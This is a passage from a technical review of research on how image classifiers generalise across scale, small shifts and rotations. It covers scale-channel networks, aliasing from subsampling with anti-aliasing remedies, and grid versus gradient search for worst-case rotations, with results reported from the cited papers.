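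Jansson and Lindeberg (2020), in *Exploring the ability of CNNs to generalise to previously unseen scales*, give a short proof that this makes the output independent of size. Write S_s for resizing by the factor s, φ for the small network and φ_s for the channel that resizes by s. If the input image f is first enlarged by t, that channel computes

```
φ_s(S_t f) = φ(S_s S_t f) = φ(S_st f) = φ_st(f)
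```

This is the output that channel st had for the original image. Resizing the input therefore moves every response to another channel without changing its value. If there is a channel for every factor, the full set of responses stays the same, and so do its maximum and average.

An invented example shows the movement, and also what goes wrong with a finite number of channels. Suppose the small network has learned digits of size 1 and there are five channels. The entries are the logits for the correct class:

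| Digit | Channel × 1/4 | × 1/2 | × 1 | × 2 | × 4 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Size 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Size 8 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |

Doubling the digit moves the 6 one column to the left, because the channel that halves the image returns the digit to its training size. No channel shrinks the image by a factor of eight, which a digit at size 8 would need, so the maximum falls to 2 and another class may score higher.

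Four channels cover all four quarter-turn orientations, and a further quarter turn only permutes them. But size has no upper or lower limit, so every real scale-channel network is invariant over a limited range only. Jansson and Lindeberg recommend a few extra channels beyond each end of the range that matters. They also train all the channels together from scratch, so that the network can learn to respond weakly to digits at the wrong size.

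The spacing of the channels matters too, because the proof covers only resizing that moves each response exactly onto another channel. In the experiments, reducing the ratio between neighbouring channels from 2 to √2 improved accuracy considerably, but reducing it further to the fourth root of 2 made little difference.

### Four designs compared

Jansson and Lindeberg compared four networks that differ in how their channels handle copies of the image at different sizes and in how they combine the channels' outputs. Each has about 70,000 parameters and four convolutional layers per channel.

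Three of the designs are foveated, meaning they process the centre of the image in more detail than the surroundings, as the eye does. Every channel takes the same number of pixels from the middle of its copy. With a 28 by 28 crop, for example, the channel with the original image would receive only the centre of the 112-pixel frame, in full detail. A channel that shrinks the image by four would receive the whole frame at a quarter of the resolution. A centred digit of any size in the range therefore fits one of the channels. FovMax takes the maximum over channels and FovAvg takes the average. FovConc places the outputs of all channels side by side, and a final fully connected layer learns how to combine them.

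The fourth design, SWMax, moves the classifier part of the network across each whole copy as a sliding window. It takes the maximum over all positions and then over all channels.

The table gives average accuracies in per cent. The columns for single-size training average over networks trained at sizes 1, 2 and 4:

| Network | Single-size training, tested at 1 to 4 | Single-size training, tested at 4 to 8 | Trained and tested at 1 to 4 |
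|---|---|---|---|
| FovAvg | 99.32 | 94.66 | 99.40 |
| FovMax | 99.32 | 93.23 | 99.32 |
| SWMax | 97.60 | 73.67 | 98.82 |
| Standard | 61.67 | 40.17 | 99.09 |
| FovConc | 59.00 | 36.56 | 99.33 |

When trained on mixed sizes, all five networks score within 0.6 points of each other over the training range. A test that used the same sizes for training and testing would have missed the difference of about 40 points between them.

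FovConc fails because nothing forces its last layer to weight the channels equally. If all training digits have size 1, that layer can rely on the few channels where size 1 gives a clear response. The weights for the other channels can take almost any value without increasing the training error. A larger digit then moves the useful response to a channel whose weights were never properly fitted. Equal weights would make the layer equivalent to average pooling, but training at one size does not lead to that solution. Adding channels made FovConc worse because it added more poorly fitted weights. The version in the single-size columns has only three channels, the best of many configurations tested, whereas the other scale-channel networks have 17.

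SWMax does much better, but its accuracy falls on large digits. After training at size 1, it averaged 97.6% on sizes 1 to 4 but 69.5% on sizes 4 to 8. An enlarged copy contains many windows that show only part of a digit, such as the curve of a 6 without its stem, and the small network may respond strongly to the wrong class in these windows. Shrunken copies produce fewer such views. The channels therefore do not process equivalent views at every size, and the maximum over them can change when the digit is resized.

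FovMax and FovAvg avoid both weaknesses because they have no trainable layer across channels and each channel receives only a central view. At any test size from 1 to 4, their accuracy varied by less than 0.2 points between training sizes.

Two further results support the explanation that responses shift between channels as the digit changes size. Jansson and Lindeberg recorded which channels contributed most to each decision, and found that the dominant channel in FovMax and FovAvg moved in proportion to the size of the digit. They also trained networks on the same images at size 2 but varied the range of sizes that the channels covered. FovMax and FovAvg recognised a wider range of sizes when their channels covered a wider range.

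These networks also help to separate the two causes of error above size 4. At the four test sizes above 4, FovAvg trained at size 1 averaged about 89% accuracy, while the standard network, also trained at size 1, averaged about 11%. Most of those digits were evidently still recognisable, so cut-off strokes explain only a small part of the standard network's errors.

### Resizing the filters instead of the image

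Enlarging an image acts like shrinking the filters, so one can also build scale channels by applying filters of several sizes to one image. All channels then share a pixel grid, which makes their results easier to combine. However, resizing the filters is hard because a 3 by 3 grid of weights has no obvious version 1.4 times as large.

Lindeberg solves this with filters defined by formulas. Each filter is a weighted sum of derivatives of a Gaussian g, the bell-shaped function commonly used for blurring. The width σ of the Gaussian sets the size of the filter. With x and y as the two image directions, and apart from constant factors, a filter is

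```
w = C₁ σ ∂g/∂x  +  C₂ σ ∂g/∂y  +  C₃ σ² ∂²g/∂x²  +  C₄ σ² ∂²g/∂x∂y  +  C₅ σ² ∂²g/∂y²
```

The first two terms respond to edges, and the other three to lines, spots and corners. Training fits the five weights C, which all channels share, while each channel has its own σ.

The powers of σ keep the responses comparable across sizes. If brightness rises by 10 grey levels per pixel across a soft edge, doubling the image's width and height reduces the slope to 5. The matching channel has twice the σ, so σ times the slope stays the same. The response at a point of the original image therefore equals the response at the corresponding point of the enlarged one. Lindeberg proves that this property holds through a stack of such layers, and taking the maximum over channels again gives invariance. The networks have only about 16,000 or 38,000 parameters, and they too recognised digits on MNIST Large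 Scale at sizes absent from training.

### From digits to photographs

White digits on black are a favourable case, because shrinking them leaves a plain black border and enlarging them crops only background until the digit reaches the frame. Jansson and Lindeberg also tested their networks on CIFAR-10 photographs resized by factors from 1/2 to 2, after training them only at the original size. The standard network's accuracy fell to about 40% at half size and 30% at double size. FovMax and FovAvg stayed above 70% at half size but reached only about 50% at double size.

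Much of that last loss was unavoidable. The test kept the frame at 32 by 32 pixels, so only the central quarter of a photograph was visible at double size. *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (2024) introduced a fairer version with a frame of 64 by 64 pixels, which holds the whole photograph at double size. At smaller sizes, mirror images of the photograph fill the rest of the frame. The paper also introduced a rescaled Fashion-MNIST with plain black borders. Scores on the two CIFAR-10 versions are not comparable, because enlargement lowers them much less in the larger frame.

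The early Gaussian derivative networks had few layers, which limited their accuracy on photographs. In *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026) extended them to 18 layers by adding the skip connections of a ResNet, and proved that these connections preserve the scaling property. Their networks have six channels spaced by a factor of √2, and no layer skips positions. They trained each design five times on images at the original size and tested it at nine sizes between 1/2 and 2 times the original.

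On rescaled Fashion-MNIST, the networks reached 94.3% accuracy at the training size and stayed close to that at other sizes, with a small drop at the smallest. On rescaled CIFAR-10, they reached 92.2 to 92.5% at the training size, depending on how they combined the channels, which was about 7 points better than the earlier Gaussian derivative networks. The gain rose to as much as 12 points on enlarged photographs and 8.5 points on shrunken ones. Extra depth therefore also improved generalisation to unseen sizes, although the proof of invariance applies equally to shallow and deep versions.

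The hardest of the new tests used STL-10, a set of 96 by 96 pixel photographs of animals and vehicles that are often off-centre. The networks scored 88.2 to 89.5% at the training size. With maximum pooling over channels, accuracy did not fall between the original and double size. With all three pooling methods, accuracy fell gradually towards half size, and the largest drop was between 9 and 11.5 points, depending on the method.

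Versions trained with only one channel served as a check on whether the channels mattered. Their accuracy on all three datasets dropped sharply on either side of the training size. The accuracy curve was somewhat flatter on STL-10, perhaps because its training photographs already show objects at various sizes.

The traffic signs and aerial images came from STIR, the benchmark that *Just a Matter of Scale?* introduced. Each object appears at 48 sizes, from 17 to 64 pixels, at a random position in a 64 by 64 pixel frame. Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained on small objects (17 to 32 pixels), medium ones (33 to 48) or large ones (49 to 64), and tested on all 48 sizes. The deeper networks were only marginally better than their predecessors at the training sizes, but their curves were flatter outside the training range. This held for all three training ranges and both kinds of image.

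They were also flatter than those of the three strongest networks from the original STIR comparison. The test sets are small, though, with 25 objects per class, or 400 traffic signs in 16 classes and 225 aerial objects in nine. At 90% accuracy, the standard error from sampling 225 objects is 2 percentage points, so small differences between networks at one size mean little. The comparison also did not match the networks' parameter counts, which the original had kept similar.

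### What limits these networks on natural images

The most obvious limit on invariance is that shrinking an image removes detail. The proof of invariance assumes a continuous image with unlimited detail, so it does not apply to features lost in resizing. Perzanowski and Lindeberg regard this loss as a likely reason for the lower accuracy at small sizes.

The mirrored borders are another likely reason, and they come from the test rather than from the networks. The STL-10 test frame measures 192 by 192 pixels. At half size the photograph covers only a sixteenth of it, and reflections fill the rest. Even at the original size, three quarters of the frame is reflection, while the training images have almost none. Cropping these test images back to 96 by 96 pixels raised accuracy by about 3 points. Cropping enlarged photographs the same way would cut off part of their content.

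Off-centre objects add a further difficulty. For Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks take their output from the central pixel of the last feature map, which suits centred objects and is far from the borders. STL-10 contains off-centre objects, so its networks take the maximum over all positions instead. About 10% of the original STL-10 images had also been removed, including images that were blurred, badly lit, severely off-centre or unsuited to mirroring, so accuracy on unselected photographs would probably be lower.

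Invariance does not guarantee the highest accuracy at the training size either. On rescaled CIFAR-10, the larger version of DISCO, a 2021 network with scale equivariance built in, did nearly 4 points better at that size, with about five times as many parameters. It fell behind once the size differed by a factor of about √2, and its accuracy collapsed on photographs enlarged further. So a network can have equivariant layers and still fail at unseen sizes. The authors do not know why, but suggest that the mirrored borders or unsuitable settings may have contributed. They ran this version of DISCO largely with its default settings but selected their own design partly for its performance across sizes, so the comparison probably favours their network.

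Computation also restricts the range. Each additional channel requires another run of the network, and memory limits restricted training on STL-10 to 17 images at a time. Training a single channel first and then copying its weights to all six for the rest of the training reduced the computation. It also improved accuracy at small sizes with the same total number of passes through the training data.

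The photographic tests all vary size by a factor of 4 or less, and MNIST Large Scale varies it by a factor of 16. Jansson and Lindeberg note that sizes in natural images can vary by a factor of 100 or more, and doubt that a network with the same processing at every scale could be invariant over such a range. A distant car may be only a few coloured pixels, while a close one shows door handles and lettering, so recognising the two may require different features.

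## Predictions that change when a photograph is resized by one pixel

The digits in MNIST Large Scale changed size in coarse steps, whereas Azulay and Weiss tested photographs with changes too small to notice. Enlarging a photograph from 100 to 101 pixels, or moving it by one pixel, changed the top-ranked class for up to 30% of images. Even a shift can change the prediction, because most practical networks have layers that skip positions.

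### Four ways to change an image by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss downloaded six networks already trained on ImageNet: VGG16 and ResNet-50 in two versions each, from the software libraries Keras and PyTorch, plus InceptionResNetV2 and DenseNet121. They drew 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set and made pairs of nearly identical images in four ways:

- **Crop:** cut out a random square, as in training, and resize it to fill the frame. For the second image, move the square diagonally by one pixel first.
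- **Black canvas:** shrink the photograph until its shorter side measures 100 pixels and place it at random on a black canvas, typically 224 pixels wide. Then move it by one pixel.
- **Filled canvas:** do the same, but fill the canvas with weighted averages of nearby pixels.
- **Resizing:** leave the photograph in place on the black canvas and enlarge it from 100 to 101 pixels.

The table shows how often the top-ranked class differed within a pair in two of these tests:

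| Network | Library | Crop | Black canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 | PyTorch | 7% | 19% |

Shifting or enlarging a photograph about 100 pixels wide by one pixel changed the more modern networks' predictions roughly 30% of the time. The rate of changed predictions differs between the two versions of ResNet-50 by more than sampling error can explain, so it does not depend on the architecture alone.

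ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many similar dog breeds, so some of these changes are probably swaps between classes with nearly equal probabilities. But such swaps don't explain all of the changes. In ResNet-50, moving a photograph on the black canvas changed the probability of the top-ranked class by about 9 percentage points on average. Each pair received one small, arbitrary adjustment, with no search for a harmful one.

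### Keeping every second value

Many layers have a stride of 2, which means that they keep only every second value in each direction. This subsampling saves computation and widens the receptive fields of later layers. It also makes the output depend on where a feature falls relative to a fixed grid, as a one-dimensional feature map shows:

```
position          0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7
feature map       0  1  0  1  0  1  0  1      mean 0.5
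even positions    0     0     0     0         mean 0
odd positions        1     1     1     1      mean 1
```

Suppose the layer always keeps the even positions. It outputs only 0s for this map, but if the image moves by one pixel, the 1s land on the even positions and the layer outputs only 1s. Global average pooling cannot remove the difference, because the two means are 0 and 1.

By the sampling theorem, samples taken every two pixels can represent only patterns that take more than four pixels to repeat, and this alternating pattern repeats every two. Blurring the map before sampling removes the problem. Averaging each value with its two neighbours, with weights of ½ for the value and ¼ for each neighbour, makes every position 0.5, so the even and odd samples agree. The blur erases the alternation, which the coarser grid could not have represented anyway.

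Azulay and Weiss prove that subsampling is harmless when the map is smooth enough. In that case a fixed interpolation function B recovers the value r(x) at every position from the values at the kept positions xᵢ:

```
r(x)     = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) B(x − xᵢ)

Σₓ r(x)  = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ)  =  K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)
```

If a feature map is smooth enough, pooling over the positions kept after subsampling gives the same result, up to a constant factor, as pooling over all positions. A shift does not change the total over all positions, so it does not change the pooled result either. Without this smoothness, exact invariance holds only for shifts that are multiples of the network's total subsampling factor. In InceptionResNetV2 this factor is 60 in each direction, so exact invariance holds for only one shift in 3,600.

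Resizing a photograph by one pixel causes the same problem. If the left edge stays in place, the middle moves by half a pixel and the right edge by a whole pixel. Enlarging the photograph by 1% hardly affects how well a filter matches a feature, but it moves features by different amounts relative to the grid.

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, traced where a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 loses shift equivariance. He used shifts in which pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other, so that borders had no effect. Every layer before the first subsampling step was perfectly equivariant. After that step, equivariance held only for shifts by multiples of two pixels, and each further subsampling step doubled this number.

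The direct fix is to stop subsampling. Azulay and Weiss trained a small network without subsampling on CIFAR-10. It was about 80% accurate, like its counterpart with subsampling, and perfectly invariant to shifts, even for photographs shrunk to sizes absent from training. However, running every layer at full resolution takes too much computation to be practical for large images, and the filters still respond best to features of one size.

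### Why random crops do not teach invariance

ImageNet training already includes random crops, so a network is as likely to receive an image as a copy of it shifted by one pixel. The network could learn smooth filters that survive subsampling, but Azulay and Weiss argue that training does little to favour them, because the network can reach zero training error by being invariant only for the kinds of image that photographers take.

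Photographs of Tibetan terriers usually show the dog's face in a centred close-up. Two researchers marked the dogs' eyes by hand and found a strong bias in both the position of the eyes and the distance between them. If this photographer's bias matters, predictions should become less stable as test images depart from it, which the researchers tested in two ways.

First they varied the size of the photograph on the black canvas. A one-pixel change altered roughly 10% of predictions when the photograph was about 220 pixels, close to the size the networks expect, and 30% when it was near 100 pixels. This test alone is ambiguous, because small photographs contain less detail and one pixel is a larger share of their width.

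The other test avoided both objections by using ordinary crops throughout. It measured how typical each image was by its average similarity to the ten training images with the most similar features in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50. Predictions almost never changed for the most typical images, but changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. Three networks showed nearly the same pattern. Atypical images also tend to get less confident predictions, which change more easily, but confidence predicted instability less well than similarity did.

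More augmentation helped mainly on images like those used in training. On CIFAR-10, training with photographs shrunk and shifted on black backgrounds made predictions more stable for such images, and training with enlarged crops did the same for enlarged crops. Neither made the networks tolerant of shifts in general.

### Objects learned in one place

Larger shifts show the effect of centred training data more clearly. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trained networks on images 50 pixels wide that always appeared at the left edge of a black 224-pixel canvas. They then tested the networks on the same images placed all over the canvas, so only the position was new.

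Most networks that started from random weights failed outside a small area around the training position, although DenseNet121 was an exception on most datasets. Pretraining on ImageNet made a large difference. On handwritten letters, it raised VGG16's accuracy across the canvas from about 5%, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing, to 84%. Pretraining on simple images, such as clothes or digits, also worked in many cases if every class had appeared all over the canvas. When each class stayed within its own region, the network did not learn to recognise classes elsewhere, even though the regions together covered the whole canvas.

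Networks that have learned to recognise objects at all positions can lose some of that ability in later training. One set of networks learned rendered three-dimensional objects at all positions on the canvas, with at least 95% accuracy. After further training on the same objects at the left edge only, their average accuracy across the canvas was 80%.

Part of the failure comes from the fully connected layers at the end of VGG16, which have separate weights for each position in the last feature maps. Using global average pooling instead, Biscione and Bowers measured about 98% accuracy across the canvas without any pretraining. ResNet-50 already has such pooling and still failed in a checkerboard pattern, which points to subsampling as another cause. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues made the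 same change to a VGG16 pretrained on photographs. This cut the average relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05, and the remaining sensitivity varied periodically with the size of the shift, as expected from subsampling.

Convolutional networks can also fail when an object touches the image border. Their layers usually pad maps with zeros, and a network trained on centred objects rarely has to recognise anything next to that padding. In *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, Szabó and Horváth (2021) shifted 100 ImageNet photographs by hand until the object touched the border. Three pretrained networks with 71 to 75% accuracy on ordinary test images scored 3 to 7% on these. Retraining VGG16 with large random shifts raised its score from 7 to 62%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by about 4 points. Padding each map with values from its opposite side raised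 the score to 66% with almost no loss on ordinary images. This padding had an advantage in the test because the shifted photographs wrapped around in the same way.

These results seem to contradict the finding that ImageNet pretraining teaches networks to tolerate shifts. The findings may differ because Biscione and Bowers continued training with objects at the left edge, which gave their networks practice with at least one border.

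### Random crops make training objects too large

Random crops also make objects look, on average, only about 0.80 times as large in testing as in training. In the most extreme case, the ratio is about a third, according to *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*. Larger test images should compensate, and the best width should be about 224/0.80, or 280 pixels. ResNet-50 can process images of this size because global average pooling works on a feature map of any size.

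The experiment agreed. A ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels scored 77.0% at that width and peaked at 78.4% at 288 pixels. As a control, the researchers trained another network on random crops of fixed size, which do not enlarge the objects:

| Test width in pixels | 64 | 128 | 224 | 256 | 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training crops of random size | 29.4% | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 77.7% |
| Training crops of fixed size | 28.1% | 63.5% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 71.7% |

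With fixed-size crops, the gain from larger test images almost disappeared, and accuracy was much lower at 384 pixels than at 224. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* supports the same explanation. In networks trained at several resolutions together, reducing the mismatch shrank both the accuracy gains at high resolutions and the losses at the lowest.

Changing the width of the image also affects pooling. At 64 pixels, ResNet-50's last feature maps shrink from 7 by 7 values to 2 by 2. The share of averages that are exactly zero rises from 0.5% to 29.8% because each covers so few values, and the classification layer's weights do not fit such inputs. Retraining this layer and the last normalisation layer, which rescales the features, on images of the test width raised accuracy from 77.7% to 79.0% at 384 pixels and from 29.4% to 41.7% at 64 pixels.

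A network trained on images 64 pixels wide scored 63.2% on images of that width, so they contain enough detail for at least that accuracy. The adapted network's shortfall of more than 20 points below that score is therefore a failure to generalise across sizes, which retraining the last layers does not fix.

Correcting the average size does not remove one-pixel effects either. When the researchers increased the test width one pixel at a time, ResNet-50's accuracy fluctuated and dropped just after each multiple of 32, where the last feature map changes size, so they used only multiples of 32.

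### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang proposed a remedy for the subsampling problem that fits into existing networks. Max pooling with stride 2 takes the maximum over every neighbourhood and then discards every second result. Zhang inserted a small fixed blur between these two steps, and did the same for strided convolutions.

```
input, repeating           0  0  1  1  0  0  1  1
maximum of each pair       0  1  1  1  0  1  1  1

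                           unshifted             shifted by one
every second value         0    1    0    1      1    1    1    1
blurred first              0.5  1    0.5  1      0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75
```

The blurred outputs still differ, but their means are now equal. On ImageNet, blurring increased how often ResNet-50 assigned two differently shifted copies of an image to the same class, from 89.2% to 91.3%. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, although blurring removes information.

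Blurring also reduced instability under small rotations and size changes. Zhang used short image sequences in which a photograph gradually moves, turns or changes size, and counted how often the top class changed from one frame to the next. Blurring reduced this rate from 4.9% to 3.8% for shifts, from 6.8% to 5.7% for rotation and from 11.3% to 9.5% for scaling. This suggests that aliasing contributes to instability under all three changes, but most of the instability remained after blurring.

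According to *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (2021), convolutional layers could in principle learn such a blur. Zhang's results suggest that training does little to encourage this. When he let training adjust the blur in a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy held steady, but agreement between predictions for shifted copies of an image fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. A fixed blur can also remove more detail than necessary, and *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) proposes one that adapts to each part of the image.

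Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks with their own methods. A one-pixel shift still changed the prediction for about 15% of photographs on the black canvas, and for up to 20% of the least typical crops. They blame the nonlinear steps that follow the blur. Their example starts with a single active position, with and without a shift:

```
unshifted
  feature map              0 0 0 1 0 0 0
  blurred                  0 1 4 6 4 1 0
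  every second value       0 4 4 0          sum 8
  values below 5 set to 0  0 0 0 0          sum 0

shifted by one
  feature map              0 0 1 0 0 0 0
  blurred                  1 4 6 4 1 0 0
  every second value       1 6 1 0          sum 8
  values below 5 set to 0  0 6 0 0          sum 6
```

The blur equalises the sums, but the threshold separates them again. A stronger blur does not solve this, because the samples still differ individually.

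### Exact invariance and its limits

Two later methods overcome this obstacle. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) use a layer that chooses which positions to keep based on the image. With stride 2 in both directions, the layer can keep any one of four grids of positions, and a shift only changes which values lie on which grid. The layer always keeps the grid with the largest sum of squares, so it keeps the same values after any whole-pixel shift. The nonlinear steps then receive identical inputs.

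*Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) instead removes aliasing from the nonlinear steps as well as from subsampling. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, extended the idea to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across all of them. They compared both methods on one such network, XCiT-Small, using random shifts with wrap-around:

| Version | ImageNet accuracy | Same class after whole-pixel shift | Same class after half-pixel shift |
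|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| Adaptive grid | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

The adaptive grid is exact for whole-pixel shifts, but this isn't guaranteed for shifts of a fraction of a pixel. The alias-free version handles both but needs more computation.

A moving camera does not wrap the scene around, however. New content enters on one side while old content leaves on the other. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by moving a crop within a larger photograph, using 1,000 photographs whose main object stayed in view. They also tested the features directly, by checking whether a shift changed which of about 1,300 images of the same class was most similar. The percentages below are for one-pixel shifts:

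| Network | Class changed, random shift | Class changed, worst shift | Most similar image changed, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 34.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |

The last column is a strict test, because two images of the same class can be almost equally similar to a third. Users would probably be more likely to notice the class changes, and by that measure the better networks had become fairly stable by 2024. It isn't clear that huge training sets are the reason. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion captioned images and was no more stable than ResNet-50, while ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet alone, was as stable as DINOv2.

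Shifman and Weiss also propose a fix that needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every possible crop of the image, and the network classifies only the crop with the highest score. After a small shift, the same crop usually still has the highest score, unless it was near the border. With this method, the worst one-pixel shift changed which image DINOv2 matched as most similar for about 5% of photographs, down from 38%. Accuracy fell by about 1.5 points because the network received a smaller part of each photograph. The method handles only small shifts by whole pixels.

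Perfect shift invariance does not make a network invariant to rotation. Chaman and Dokmanić flipped the CIFAR-10 test photographs vertically, which is equivalent to a half turn plus a left-right mirroring, and their networks had already been trained on mirrored images. The network with the adaptive grid still gave every shifted copy of a flipped photograph the same class as the unshifted version, but its accuracy fell from 94.0% to 44.8%.

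## Searching for the worst rotation within 30 degrees

Azulay and Weiss made one arbitrary small change to each photograph, whereas Engstrom and colleagues (2019) looked for the most damaging change. For each test image, they searched a fixed set of rotations and shifts for one that made the network misclassify the image. Worst-case accuracy is the share of test images for which this search finds no such change.

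The set combines rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction with horizontal and vertical shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size. With the centre of the image as the origin, a pixel at (u, v) moves to

```
u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

θ        between −30° and 30°
δu, δv   up to 3 pixels either way (MNIST, CIFAR-10) or 24 pixels (ImageNet)
```

These limits keep the transformed image similar to the original, so its label stays the same. They also allow far less rotation than a full sweep, which includes half turns.

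### Four ways to choose a transformation

Engstrom and colleagues compared four methods:

- A random test draws one combination of angle and shift for each image.
- Worst-of-ten draws ten combinations and keeps the one on which the network does worst.
- Gradient search starts from a random combination and adjusts it in 200 small steps. Each step goes in the direction that most increases the loss, a measure of error that grows as the probability of the correct class falls.
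- Grid search tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, which are 2 degrees apart. That makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 versions of each image.

Grid search is feasible only because the transformation has three parameters. Trying two brightness values for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit would mean testing 2⁷⁸⁴ images.

The networks were a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, all with standard training. Their accuracies, in per cent, were:

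| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random transformation | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of ten | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid search, shifts only | 89.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Grid search, rotations only | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |
| Grid search, both | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

Rotations alone caused more failures than shifts alone on all three datasets. On MNIST, the network failed on 29% of digits under rotations alone and 10% under shifts alone, so at most 39% failed under one or the other. It failed on 74% when the search covered the full grid of rotations and shifts combined. Testing rotations and shifts separately would therefore have missed the failures on more than a third of all digits.

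On ImageNet, accuracy under one random transformation was twice the worst-case figure. The size of this gap depends on how failures are spread over the images. If every photograph had the same 36.6% chance of failing under a random transformation, only 0.634¹⁰, or about 1%, would survive ten draws. In fact 47.8% did, so failures cluster on certain photographs. But many of the survivors still had a rarer weakness, since going from ten draws to the whole grid cost another 16 points. If an image fails under a share q of the transformations, ten random draws find a failure with probability

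```
1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

q =  1%:   10%
q =  5%:   40%
q = 20%:   89%
```

Engstrom and colleagues report that most images failed under only a few of the 775 combinations, though a considerable minority failed under 20% or more. Testing ten randomly drawn combinations usually finds a failure for an image in that minority, but often finds none for the other images that can fail.

### Why gradient search misses most failures

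Gradient search is the usual way to find adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network fail. It reliably finds nearly the worst changes to individual pixels, but it barely worked for rotations and shifts. On ImageNet, 200 steps of search left accuracy at 63.1%, almost the same as one random transformation. On CIFAR-10, it found slightly fewer failures than one random transformation did.

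The cause is the shape of the loss. Engstrom and colleagues plotted it against angle and shift for a few images and saw many separate peaks, most of them too low to change the prediction. An invented example with one parameter shows the effect:

```
angle    0°    5°    10°   15°   20°   25°   30°
loss     0.2   0.5   0.3   0.2   0.4   1.9   0.6
```

The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. When the loss is below 0.69, this probability exceeds one half, so the prediction is correct. At 25 degrees the probability is only 15%. A search that starts at 2 degrees climbs to the low peak at 5 degrees and stays there, because every small step away reduces the loss. The search reaches the failure at 25 degrees only if it starts beyond about 15 degrees. On MNIST the loss had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no useful direction.

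A search over pixel values can move in hundreds or thousands of directions, and in earlier experiments different starting points led to similarly high losses. A search over only three parameters has few ways to escape a local maximum where the loss is low.

*Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017) introduced ManiFool, a gradient-based search, and used it to show that small, sometimes imperceptible transformations make ImageNet networks misclassify images. Any failure such a search finds is real, but finding none is weak evidence of robustness. For this reason, Engstrom and colleagues doubted that ManiFool comes close to the worst case.

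Gradient search again did no better than random search when Theau and Ducoffe (2026) tested a system for landing aircraft in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*. In this system, a ResNet-101 locates the four corners of the runway in a camera image, and a geometric solver calculates the aircraft's position from them. Theau and Ducoffe rotated 100 images by up to 30 degrees, filled the empty borders with reflections of the image, and counted a position error above 1,000 metres as a failure.

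The best method in their test was GeoRobust, which needs no gradients. It divides the range of angles into intervals, tests a point in each and keeps splitting the intervals that could still contain the worst angle. It found the most failures for every range of angles they tried. At distances under 2,600 metres from the runway, rotations of about 15 degrees were enough to make more than 90% of images fail. Further away it took about 30 degrees. (If the network missed the runway altogether, the test counted this as an error of 5,000 metres.)

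*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) had earlier used GeoRobust to compare eighteen ImageNet classifiers. The search combined rotations of up to 20 degrees with shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and size changes of up to 10%. Networks with more parameters tended to be more robust, and extra depth seemed to help more than extra width. The large version of BEiT, a vision transformer, ranked first for robustness.

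### Scattered angles

Engstrom and colleagues also marked which of the 31 angles the network got wrong for each of 50 random ImageNet photographs. The wrong angles were scattered among correct ones rather than forming one block at each end of the range. The network might misclassify a photograph at 8 degrees, classify it correctly at 10 and 12, and misclassify it again at 14.

For many images, the angles at which the network fails are scattered across the range rather than all lying beyond some limit, so testing only the two ends is not enough. This scatter also contributes to the gap between average and worst-case accuracy.

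Aliasing may cause some of the scatter. Turning a 299-pixel photograph by 2 degrees moves the middle of each edge by about 5 pixels and the corners by about 7, and Azulay and Weiss saw predictions change after a shift of one pixel, so a grid with 2-degree steps can miss failures between its angles. The 31.4% on ImageNet is therefore an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy over the continuous range.

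### Cropping is not the main cause

The black-canvas control also ruled out cropping as the explanation for failures under rotations combined with shifts, as it had for rotation alone. Under the full grid, networks trained and tested on the canvas scored 15.4% on ImageNet and 6.6% on CIFAR-10.

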